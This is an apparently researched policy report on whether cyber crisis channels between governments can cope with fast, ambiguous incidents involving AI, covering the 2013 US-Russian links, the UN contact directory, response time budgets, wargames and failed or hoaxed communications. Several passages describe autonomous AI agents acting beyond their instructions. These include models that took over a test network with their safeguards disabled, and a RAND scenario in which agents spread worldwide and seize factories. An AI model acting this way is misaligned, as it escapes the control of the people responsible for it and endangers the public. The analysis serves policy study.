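# Whether cyber crisis channels can manage ambiguous, machine-speed incidents involving AI

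## What cyber crisis channels are and what they are for

A cyber crisis channel is a standing arrangement for governments to contact each other during a cyber incident, such as a break-in to a ministry's computers, a ransomware attack that locks a hospital's records until someone pays, or malicious software that cuts off part of a power grid. Governments set these channels up in advance because cyberattacks are easy to misread. The victim usually sees the damage before it knows who caused it, and the machines that delivered the attack may be in a country whose government had no part in it. Contacting that government in time may keep the victim's government from responding to a wrong guess with sanctions or a counterattack.

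Diplomats count cyber crisis channels among confidence-building measures, which Cold War rivals developed for military matters and states later extended to other fields. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a chapter for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines the cyber version as measures that states agree on to reduce misunderstandings, misperceptions and other sources of tension in their use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). ICTs is the UN's usual term for computers and networks.

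There are four kinds of cyber crisis channel, which differ in who answers and what the caller can expect. People often use "hotline" loosely for all of them.

| Kind | What it is | An example | Who sits at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A direct, reserved voice or text link between leaders, ministries or militaries | The White House–Kremlin voice line for cyber incidents (2013) | The US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the Deputy Secretary of Russia's Security Council |
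| Point of contact | A named official or office that another state may contact about a cyber incident | The UN directory (2024) | A diplomatic and a technical contact in each participating state |
| Notification pledge | A promise to tell another state about a defined kind of incident | The US-Soviet agreement to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles (1988) | Duty staff at the State Department and at the Russian defence ministry |
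| Technical channel | A link between incident-response teams, for evidence and repair and not for political messages | The US-Russian exchange of technical warnings (2013) | The two countries' computer emergency teams |

The table includes the missile agreement, which does not cover computers, as an example of a firm pledge. The agreement defines the event, requires at least 24 hours' notice, and makes clear to both sides where the message goes. Cyber arrangements are rarely this specific.

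Police forces also use the round-the-clock network under the Convention on Cybercrime to contact each other across borders about computer crime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hotlines for the Digital Age* (2023) distinguishes this network from crisis contacts, which are for telling another government that an incident has become a matter of national importance.

### The three links of June 2013

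The United States and Russia agreed on three links in June 2013, and they are still a good model of how the different kinds of link fit together. The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013), issued on 17 June, recognised political-military, criminal and terrorist threats in the use of ICTs, so the links had to be of some use even when neither government was behind an attack. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* gives the details.

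At the working level, the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart were to exchange, on a continuing basis, indicators "appearing to originate from each other's territory". An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, that defenders can search for or block. This wording meant that an American analyst could send Moscow an address in Russia without accusing the Russian government, and a Russian analyst could act on it without admitting responsibility.

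The governments were to send each other formal questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1987 to set up these offices to exchange messages about arms control. The American office is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), technical staff at the American office keep the line open 24 hours a day, translate each incoming message at once and pass it to the agencies concerned. They also send messages to Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements, some of which cover cyber matters. The Chinese edition, *降低核風險中心* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), adds that the American and Russian staffs contact each other every two hours to test the line.

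In a cyber incident, an agency in Washington drafts a question, the State Department's duty staff send it, and their counterparts in Moscow pass it to whichever Russian authority is competent to reply. The duty staff can confirm that the question arrived, but they do not know whether a Russian unit was inside an American network, and would have no authority to say so if they did. Although the White House put this link under the heading "Exchange of Notifications", the text below the heading describes inquiries. Each side gained a reliable way to ask the other about an incident, but neither promised in that text to report incidents unprompted.

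The voice line connected the US Cybersecurity Coordinator with the Deputy Secretary of the Russian Security Council, in case they needed to manage a crisis directly. It was to be part of the secure hotline that the two governments already had. Michael Daniel and Nikolay Klimashin, who then held the two posts, also knew each other. According to the White House, they chaired a meeting of the working group on carrying out the 2013 measures.

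It is unclear how much of this survives. Washington sent a message over the nuclear-centre link in 2016, and relations have since become far worse. Digital Watch's *US diplomat* reports that Washington shut the only bilateral channel on cybersecurity with Moscow on 7 April 2022, but that Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, later told journalists it was still open, without giving details. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the nuclear centres' own line stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that hotlines between the two countries were still working, according to Москва 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают работать* (2026). These statements don't establish whether anyone would answer the voice line meant for cyber incidents.

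### The UN directory and the OSCE measures

Most governments have no dedicated line to distant capitals, and many would not know whom to call there. The UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory is for these governments. Each participating state names a diplomatic contact and a technical contact, whom officials in other states can look up and write to. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs launched the directory on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had nominated contacts, as Dominioni recounts. By July 2026, 125 of the UN's 193 members had done so, according to Russia's delegate at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The Global Mechanism is the permanent UN forum on ICT security, and it took over the directory from an earlier working group.

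The Office for Disarmament Affairs tests the list by emailing each contact a "ping" and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025, the Office, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union also ran a first simulation exercise. States have not yet agreed on a standard form for messages. The Office circulated an example in 2025, and at the July 2026 session Thailand asked for fields for a message's urgency and confidentiality. Russia accepted the draft as a basis for diplomats but wanted precise technical data in the version for technical staff.

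The argument over forms reflects a disagreement about what the directory is for. Russia, which proposed it, described it to the United Nations session as a professional alternative to public accusations that Russia considers unfounded, and complained that some governments ignore its requests for political reasons. The European Union takes a narrower view. The *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the directory as a voluntary tool for cases where a state has no other contact, and says it should not replace relationships that already work. Australia, at the same session, warned against using the directory to overwhelm the contacts of small states. Vanuatu explained that this is a real danger because the same few officials must run its UN contact, the cybercrime network, the links between response teams and the regional arrangements.

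These positions matter in a crisis because a receiving government that believes the sender is using the directory to build a political case has a reason to answer slowly or not at all. A listed name gives the sender an address, at best a tested one, but does not oblige anyone to reply.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include both Russia and the United States, reached similar arrangements earlier. Its members adopted 11 transparency measures in 2013 and five co-operative ones in 2016. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* says the measures are not legally binding, though all members have made a political commitment to them. The 2013 measures include voluntary consultations to reduce the risk of misperception and military tension, according to Digital Watch. The 2016 measures include work towards authorised and protected lines of communication,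 according to Digital Watch's *OSCE confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of conflict*. The OSCE also has its own network of contacts. According to its timeline of the measures, its secretariat first tested in November 2016 whether those contacts responded.

### What officials use a channel for

Suppose the power fails across one region of a country, and engineers trace the commands that opened the breakers to rented servers in a neighbouring state. The two governments are on poor terms. Officials with a working channel could use it in several ways, each with different requirements.

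A crisis channel could carry a warning. The victim's response team sends the malicious file's fingerprint to the neighbour's team, which searches its own grid for the file. A warning is most useful before the file arrives, so speed matters a great deal. Trust matters less, because the engineers who receive the fingerprint can search for the file and examine any matches themselves. They still need some trust to block traffic on a rival's word, since a false indicator could lead them to cut off a legitimate service.

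They could ask whether the neighbour knows what those servers are doing, and whether it will shut them down. The question has to arrive before the victim's leaders decide how to respond. They can ask without trusting the neighbour, but need some trust in it to use the answer.

The neighbour could then deny responsibility. A prompt denial reaches the victim's leaders while they are still deciding, but a guilty government would send the same denial just as promptly, so the leaders need some separate reason to believe it. The same problem affects reassurances, such as a promise to seize the servers or a statement that no further attack is coming. A state's statement that it did not do something, will not do it, or will stop it is called an assurance. The victim cannot inspect the other government's networks or orders, so it has to judge the assurance by the sender's record and by whatever it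 can check.

A government that asks for help with a cyber incident needs it quickly because patients or customers are waiting. It also needs to trust the helpers, because foreign engineers let into a hospital's network will see its weaknesses. Tonga told the United Nations session of July 2026 that partners it already knew had helped it quickly after an attack on its health system in 2025. Its response team had been working with others in the Pacific since 2016. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible for the attack.

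Coordinating repair is the slowest job. Two teams may need days or weeks to remove an intruder from shared systems, compare logs and confirm that nothing remains. Their technical staff need to stay in steady contact, but political leaders usually don't need to be involved.

A conversation can help even when it solves no technical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a government may lack the skill or police capacity to stop an attack from its territory, and that talking may still lower tension. It also concedes that a list of contacts will not soon change the behaviour of a state that knowingly ignores criminals.

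The four kinds of channel do not cover all of these jobs well. Response teams are well placed to exchange warnings quickly, but they have no authority to speak for their governments about intentions. A security council's deputy secretary has that authority but may need an hour to consult several agencies before giving an accurate answer. During the power failure, the victim wants a fast answer about intentions, which is the hardest kind for these channels to supply.

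### An unknown author, effects in minutes and an AI operator

Governments designed most of these channels for crises that last several days and involve human operators and known adversaries. Whether the channels can manage an incident involving AI depends on how well they work when it is unclear who is responsible, when the effects spread within minutes, and when the operator may be an AI agent. Any one of these conditions can occur without the others.

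The oldest of these problems is uncertainty about who is behind an incident. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation and who is responsible for it, and those can be different parties. A criminal gang may have launched the attack from a state that hired it, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, after a series of ransomware attacks on American infrastructure in 2021, President Biden's administration said it regularly talked to Moscow about such incidents. The attackers were in Russia, which was reason enough to contact Moscow, whatever the Russian government's role. Côte d'Ivoire's delegate told the United Nations session that doubt can extend to an incident's intention and scale as well as its origin, and urged states to establish the facts before accusing anyone.

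Speed is a separate problem from ambiguity, because a state may know who is attacking it and still have no time to call. An attack runs at machine speed when software carries out its steps without waiting for a person to choose or approve the next one. The whole attack, from first entry to damage, can then be over in minutes or less. To use a crisis channel, people still have to notice the attack, find the right counterpart, agree on a wording and read the reply.

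An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without approval of each step. A computer worm, an older kind of program that copies itself from machine to machine, also runs at machine speed, but it follows rules that its author fixed in advance, so an engineer who takes it apart can often work out what it will do. An agent can look for another way in when defenders close the one it was using, and it may do things that the people who launched it neither ordered nor expected. In the example of the power failure, the neighbouring government might truthfully reply that nobody gave the order to open the breakers. That would settle the question of intent, but not whether the agent was still running, who could stop it or whether the government was responsible for it anyway.

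Diplomats have begun to take up AI, and the 2026 US-China channel for AI incidents is one result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, named AI among the pressing issues when she opened the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The mechanism's expert groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Dominioni lists the eight voluntary measures that UN members have adopted so far. They cover contacts, dialogue, exchanges of information, training, exercises, infrastructure and work with companies, but none deals specifically with AI agents.

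## Comparing the speed of an attack with the speed of a channel

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline because their messages had been dangerously slow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a settlement proposal of about 3,000 words from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Before President Kennedy's advisers had agreed on an answer, a second message arrived from Moscow with harder terms. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link, which began working that August.

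The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, so leaders could exchange several messages even with half-day delays. The usual objection to cyber crisis channels is that a machine-speed attack leaves no time for this. Whether that matters depends on what the victim wants the rival's answer for. A channel may be much too slow to prevent the damage but still fast enough to inform the response, because an attack's effect time (how long it takes to do its damage) can be much shorter than the decision time (how long leaders have before they must choose a response).

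### A time budget for one question

In the earlier example of the regional power failure, the victim's government would have to go through several steps to get an answer from its neighbour about the rented servers.

The engineers must first establish that they are dealing with an attack and not a fault. A blackout is obvious, but intruders who are quietly stealing data can go unnoticed for weeks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days before discovery for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025.

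The electricity company then needs to tell the government. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that private firms own most critical infrastructure in the United States and, with some exceptions, have no duty to cooperate with federal agencies.

The next step is clearance, in which the foreign ministry, the intelligence services, the military and the leader's office have to agree on what to ask and how much of what they know to disclose. This can be slow even within one government. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates the civilian response to a major cyberattack, but according to CSIS it lacks clear authority to direct other departments in a crisis. A wide attack could also disrupt the phones and email officials would use to consult each other.

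Once officials have agreed on a text, someone translates it and sends it. The neighbour's officials must then ask their own ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, and the company that rents out the servers, some of which may be reluctant to answer. The officials then clear a reply, translate it and send it back.

The table gives two versions of this budget, counted from the moment the power fails. The durations are assumed for illustration. In the first version, both governments have staffed lines, translators on duty and officials who have practised. In the second, neither government has practised and the power fails at a weekend.

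| Step | Well-prepared governments | Unprepared governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Internal reporting | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Clearance | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Translation | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Transmission | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| The rival's own inquiry | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Reply | 40 minutes | 10 hours |
| **Total** | **5 hours** | **60 hours** |

Transmission takes five of the 300 minutes in the first version, so an instantaneous link would save less than 2% of the time. The 1963 hotline sped up transmission when it was very slow. In a modern cyber incident, most of the delay comes from people finding out what happened and agreeing on what they may say. Clearance, the rival's inquiry and the reply together take three hours and 40 minutes, almost three-quarters of the total.

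A question is also useful before anyone answers it. In the budget's well-prepared case, it reaches the neighbour after two hours and 20 minutes, and the neighbour can then shut the servers down if it wants to. A technical warning between response teams could go out sooner because it doesn't have to wait for clearance.

Suppose that the attack does its damage within ten minutes and that the victim's leaders will meet after 24 hours to choose a response. Neither pair of governments can exchange messages in time to prevent a blackout. The well-prepared pair has an answer 19 hours before the meeting, and the unprepared pair gets one 36 hours after it. If the leaders have to decide within three hours, even the well-prepared pair will only have delivered the question by then.

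### How fast attacks move

Security firms often measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time from entering a network to moving to other machines inside it. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. It called this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout it saw took 27 seconds, and one intruder began copying data out of a network within four minutes of getting in. Ten average breakouts could happen one after another in the five hours that two well-prepared governments need to exchange a question and an answer.

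Criminal groups that specialise in breaking into networks often give their access to a second group, which locks the victim's files and demands a ransom. Mandiant measured the time before this hand-off, and Kutscher reports that the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second can start at once. A defender who used to have most of a working day to deal with an alert that looked minor may now have almost no time. Kutscher doesn't attribute this to AI, and says that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and system failures.

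Attackers also often use a software flaw before its maker has released a repair. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to minus seven days, meaning that attackers began using it, on average, a week before the patch came out. In CrowdStrike's data, attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. The mean may mislead somewhat, because a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months would lower it a lot. But a government that waits for a published flaw before warning its neighbours will often be too late, so the earliest useful warning has to come from a victim.

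These figures show that intruders regularly get through the early stages of an attack faster than officials could draft a message about it. They mostly describe criminals, though, and don't show how quickly a state could damage a power grid. They also come from companies that sell protection against those criminals. Self-copying programs can be faster still. The Slammer worm of 2003 reached most of the machines it could infect in about ten minutes.

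The best recent evidence on AI agents that work without human help is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reports on two OpenAI models that attacked the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. The network had stronger defences than an earlier range that a model first completed in April 2026, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models took over the network in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

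The run times are more relevant to crisis channels than the success rates. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

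The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed and blocked the intrusion, and the runs might have taken longer without the error.

The AI agent's 15 hours and the criminal's 29-minute breakout time measure different things. Breakout time covers an intruder's first move inside a network, often a poorly defended one, while the institute timed the takeover of a whole network that its designers had tried to secure. The longer time may not help the victim, whose time budget starts only when somebody notices the attack. An agent could spend 15 hours quietly gaining control of a power company's network and then open the breakers in seconds.

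The low cost may also overload crisis channels. At the median price, 100 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $16,800. A government could face many incidents at once, and the few officials who can clear messages to a rival would have to handle all of them. The neighbour's inquiry would then probably take longer than the two hours allowed.

### Why a slow channel may still be fast enough

Defenders of crisis channels reply that diplomats are there to influence the victim's decision to retaliate, while engineers stop the malware by disconnecting machines and blocking traffic. The decision to retaliate usually takes hours or days, because leaders want to know how bad the damage is, who caused it and what their allies will support. Attribution latency, the time before a state is willing to name who caused an incident, is often much longer than 60 hours. If a government needs two weeks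 to decide whom to blame, even the unprepared neighbour's answer arrives before that decision.

Serious operations also take a long time to prepare. The hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had been inside the electricity companies' networks for at least six months. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers must trade off speed, intensity of effects and control. If they hurry a powerful operation, they are more likely to lose control of it, as the hackers behind the NotPetya malware did in 2017. Kutscher's figures for 2025 also suggest that state hackers are often patient, since the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before discovery. Spying isn't the same as preparing sabotage, but a long stay gives the victim a chance to find the intruder and raise the matter with the other government before anything breaks.

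Cyber incidents have rarely led to wider conflict. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Erica and Shawn Lonergan, 2023) attributes this partly to the limits of cyber operations. States can't easily produce them on demand, and their effects are often modest and temporary, so they are a poor way to hit back hard at short notice. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) reports a different kind of restraint. Americans surveyed showed less support for retaliating with force after a cyberattack than after an attack that did similar damage by other means.

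This is good evidence that a cyberattack does not usually start a rapid exchange of attacks. It is weaker evidence about future attacks that do much more harm, because survey respondents don't have to worry about what the attacker will do next and most of the historical cases involve limited damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have seldom had broad and lasting effects, for reasons that AI could change. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work within complicated secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

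The British tests support Sulmeyer on that point, because the models did skilled work for many hours without human help. But it is easier to check whether an attack has taken over a company's network than to predict how a national grid will behave when several substations fail together. An attacker who cares about the consequences may still need months of study, but a criminal group or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions might not care and could move much sooner.

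So far, AI seems to have changed mainly the pace and number of attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, and their attacks cheaper to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

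### When leaders have less time

The defence of slow channels holds only if a person decides whether to retaliate and can wait for an answer. A government can lose that time by automating its response. Some automatic measures, such as blocking traffic from a suspicious address, are fairly harmless to other states, but others act outside the victim's own network. If the victim's software disables the rented servers in the neighbouring state, it may also disable a clinic that uses the same machines. The neighbour's software might then treat this as an attack and respond, giving both states a reason to retaliate before a duty officer has translated the first question.

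Analysts call an extreme version of this a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the concern that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to unintended escalation. In a purely digital exchange, decision time could shrink to the few seconds the software needs to react. A human channel would not help during that exchange, but it could help afterwards if leaders on both sides want to explain what their systems did and turn them off.

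Defenders have so far been slower than attackers to automate. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Automating more slowly leaves more decisions to people, which gives a crisis channel some time to work. This may not last if governments conclude that human defenders cannot keep up.

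A government can also lose time by giving its commanders authority in advance. A commander who may disrupt an attacker's servers under agreed conditions doesn't have to wait for the president or prime minister. In 2018 the Trump administration loosened American rules so that the Defense Department could approve some cyber operations without a full review by other agencies. Such arrangements help a military act before an opportunity disappears, but the hotline may then reach a leader who isn't directing the operation. If a rival's answer is convincing, the leader still has to find the commander and order a halt. That step uses more of the available time, and the commander may already have acted.

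How long leaders have to respond to a cyberattack depends on what they fear will happen next as well as on the attack itself. They have the least time during a military crisis. If the power fails at a naval base while two fleets are facing each other, the base's government may suspect that a missile attack will follow. It might then have minutes to decide whether to disperse its ships or fire first. In a quiet month, it would have days to investigate the same failure.

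Governments can wait longer if they believe their forces would survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, says the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons include the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the possibility that machines will bypass the points at which people could stop an escalation. But it argues that stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government sure of this ability can wait five hours for an answer about a blackout, but one that thinks the blackout has disabled its warning radars may feel it has to act at once.

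### Two RAND wargames

No real crisis has yet tested this, so analysts have used wargames, in which people play out the decisions of governments or armed forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes an early wargame on machine-speed conflict involving conventional forces. Players chose how much autonomy to give the military systems they commanded.

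Some players used those settings to signal resolve by giving their machines more freedom. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting human deterrence signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. For instance, a leader might say over a hotline that her ships were pulling back, but the other side's software might continue to treat them as a threat. The call would make no difference unless her counterpart changed the software's settings.

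The study was exploratory and came out before today's AI agents existed, so it is weak evidence of how often such escalation would happen. It suggests a channel may be most useful before fighting starts, when the two sides could still tell each other how much autonomy they have given their machines.

RAND returned to the subject in 2025 with a scenario about a cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, each with different participants, 50 in all. About a third were current or former US officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. They played the senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

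In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, intelligence officials confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

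The players' advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and want to get ahead of possible Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they thought Washington would have to work quickly with Beijing to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

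Smith and colleagues also report that uncertainty about further attacks inclined the players towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. The first attack had already done its damage, but fear of a second gave the players a reason to act before they knew who was responsible. This is a problem for anyone who relies on leaders taking days to decide.

The exercise can't show whether a call to Beijing would have helped, because everyone played on the American side and no Chinese team could reply. The organisers also decided in advance that attribution would take a week. In a real incident it could take much longer, and officials might never be as certain as the players were in the second turn.

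Players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can begin this work at home while it waits for a rival's answer. If the measures make a second attack less dangerous, its leaders can wait longer before deciding whether to retaliate.

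## Getting the message to the right person and proving who sent it

The five-hour exchange between two well-prepared governments depends on a duty officer receiving the question, believing it is genuine and passing it to someone who can answer. Real messages have failed at each of these steps, before anyone could consider their contents.

### A notice that went astray

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo to say that scientists would launch three rockets from Andøya, off Norway's north-west coast, on whichever days between 15 January and 10 February suited their research. One was a four-stage Black Brant XII, much bigger than anything launched there before. The ministry asked the embassies to tell their governments and said no reply was needed.

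The Black Brant rocket, launched on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights, surprised the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military's European Command. Its path resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine, and Russian planners feared that such a missile could explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. The warning system raised the alarm, but within minutes the crews saw that the rocket posed no threat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said the next day that the alert had led him to use, for the first time, the briefcase that connected him with his military chiefs.

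Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of how dangerous this was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and says the Russian system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile. Podvig had talked to people who knew the system, and Yeltsin had a motive to remind the world of his arsenal because his army was struggling in Chechnya. The case is therefore better evidence that a notice can get lost than that war was close.

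It is still unclear where the notice was lost. It may have got stuck in the Russian bureaucracy, or it may have reached officers who had seen more than 600 launches from Andøya and did not notice that this rocket was different. Norway had not asked for a reply, so it could not tell from the lack of one whether the notice had reached the right people. A cyber warning could be lost in the same way between a foreign ministry's listed contact and a power company's control room, and routine contact checks only test whether the first official answers.

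### Refused calls and cut lines

An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, the South China Morning Post reported. Washington said the balloon was spying, while New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) reported that Beijing called it a stray civilian airship. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a Chinese defence spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the shoot-down had not created "a proper atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the failure to talk complicated the White House's effort to avoid further escalation.

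Austin wanted to talk because relations were tense, and Wei refused for much the same reason. Walker and Wehsener (2022), in *To the Point of Failure*, cite the analyst Tong Zhao, who says Chinese officials fear that rivals will use such lines to spread disinformation. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that China also puts off talking as a tactic, by supporting better crisis communication only after wider security conditions improve. Both explanations could be true. Beijing did complain to the US embassy two days after the shoot-down, but an embassy complaint is a slow way to ask what the other side's forces are about to do.

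Japan has had a similar experience with the hotline its defence ministry opened with China's in March 2023. In December 2025, after Chinese military aircraft pointed radar at Japanese jets, sources said the line did not appear to be working, according to Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025). A caller may not be able to tell whether an unanswered call is a refusal or a technical fault.

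Cutting a communication line can also be a political gesture. In 2020 North Korea blew up the liaison office it shared with South Korea as part of an effort to sever communications. In June 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that all channels to the North had been cut, including the emergency hotlines, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026).

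On 21 September 2026, a landmine injured three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. South Korea's military and the UN Command investigated and concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted mines south of the border. North Korea called the findings fabricated, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026).

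The two governments have had to conduct this dispute in public. A month after the explosion, South Korea's defence ministry proposed military talks in a statement addressed to Pyongyang (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*). Public statements arrive quickly, but each government's citizens read them too, which makes it hard to ask a tentative question or make a quiet concession. The governments could instead go through an intermediary. After the North accused the South of sending drones into its airspace in January 2026, Bosack (2026) suggested the UN Command for this role in *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea*.

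The lines that remain may be poorly protected. Saltman and Xiong (2026) explain in *Someone may have hacked the North Korean UN mission's voicemail* that the mission's telephone number, listed in the UN's members' directory, has for 29 years been one of the few ways to contact the North Korean government. In October 2026, callers heard a profane greeting that mocked the country's food shortages. Someone who can change a greeting might also be able to listen to callers' messages.

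### The hoax call of November 2008

Late on 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began killing people in Mumbai, a man called the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. Zardari's staff put him through, and the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted at once against those behind the attack.

According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistan then put its air force on its highest alert, and fighters flew patrols with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and a security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops to the Indian border. The alarm lasted nearly 24 hours. It subsided after Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night and he told her he had not spoken to Zardari.

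Investigators later told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani jail who wanted to raise tension between the two countries. He had also tried other offices. NDTV reported that when he rang Mukherjee's office as "Zardari", the operator made some checks and told him the minister would get in touch instead. American officials also stopped a call to Rice from someone posing as Mukherjee.

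Pakistan had a procedure that would probably have stopped him too. Staff were supposed to write down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission and then ring back. They skipped all of this because the situation was so tense. According to Dawn (2008), information minister Sherry Rehman later insisted that they had verified the call by caller ID, which showed an official number at the Indian ministry, but callers can falsify caller ID.

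### How a link proves identity

Neither Sheikh nor later hoaxers needed voice-cloning software. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists 20 successful hoaxes on political leaders between 2003 and 2022, most of them by the Russian comedians known as Vovan and Lexus. Poland's president spent ten minutes talking to someone posing as the UN secretary-general. In March 2022, somebody claiming to work at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a request to a British government department, which forwarded it to the defence ministry, and the defence secretary then took a video call from someone posing as Ukraine's prime minister. Walker attributes these failures mainly to weak procedures, and adds that leaders probably overestimate how well they know one another. AI imitation makes the weakness worse, because a caller who looks and sounds right can stay on the line longer and ask for more.

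To set up a pre-shared key, officials from the two governments meet before a crisis, and each side takes away a copy of the same long random number. The sender's device uses the number to encrypt the message and calculate a short tag. The receiver's device repeats the calculation with its own copy and rejects the message if the tags differ, so imitating a president's voice is useless without the number. But the key identifies the device, not the person using it. An attacker could imitate the president to the president's own staff and persuade them to send a false message over the genuine link.

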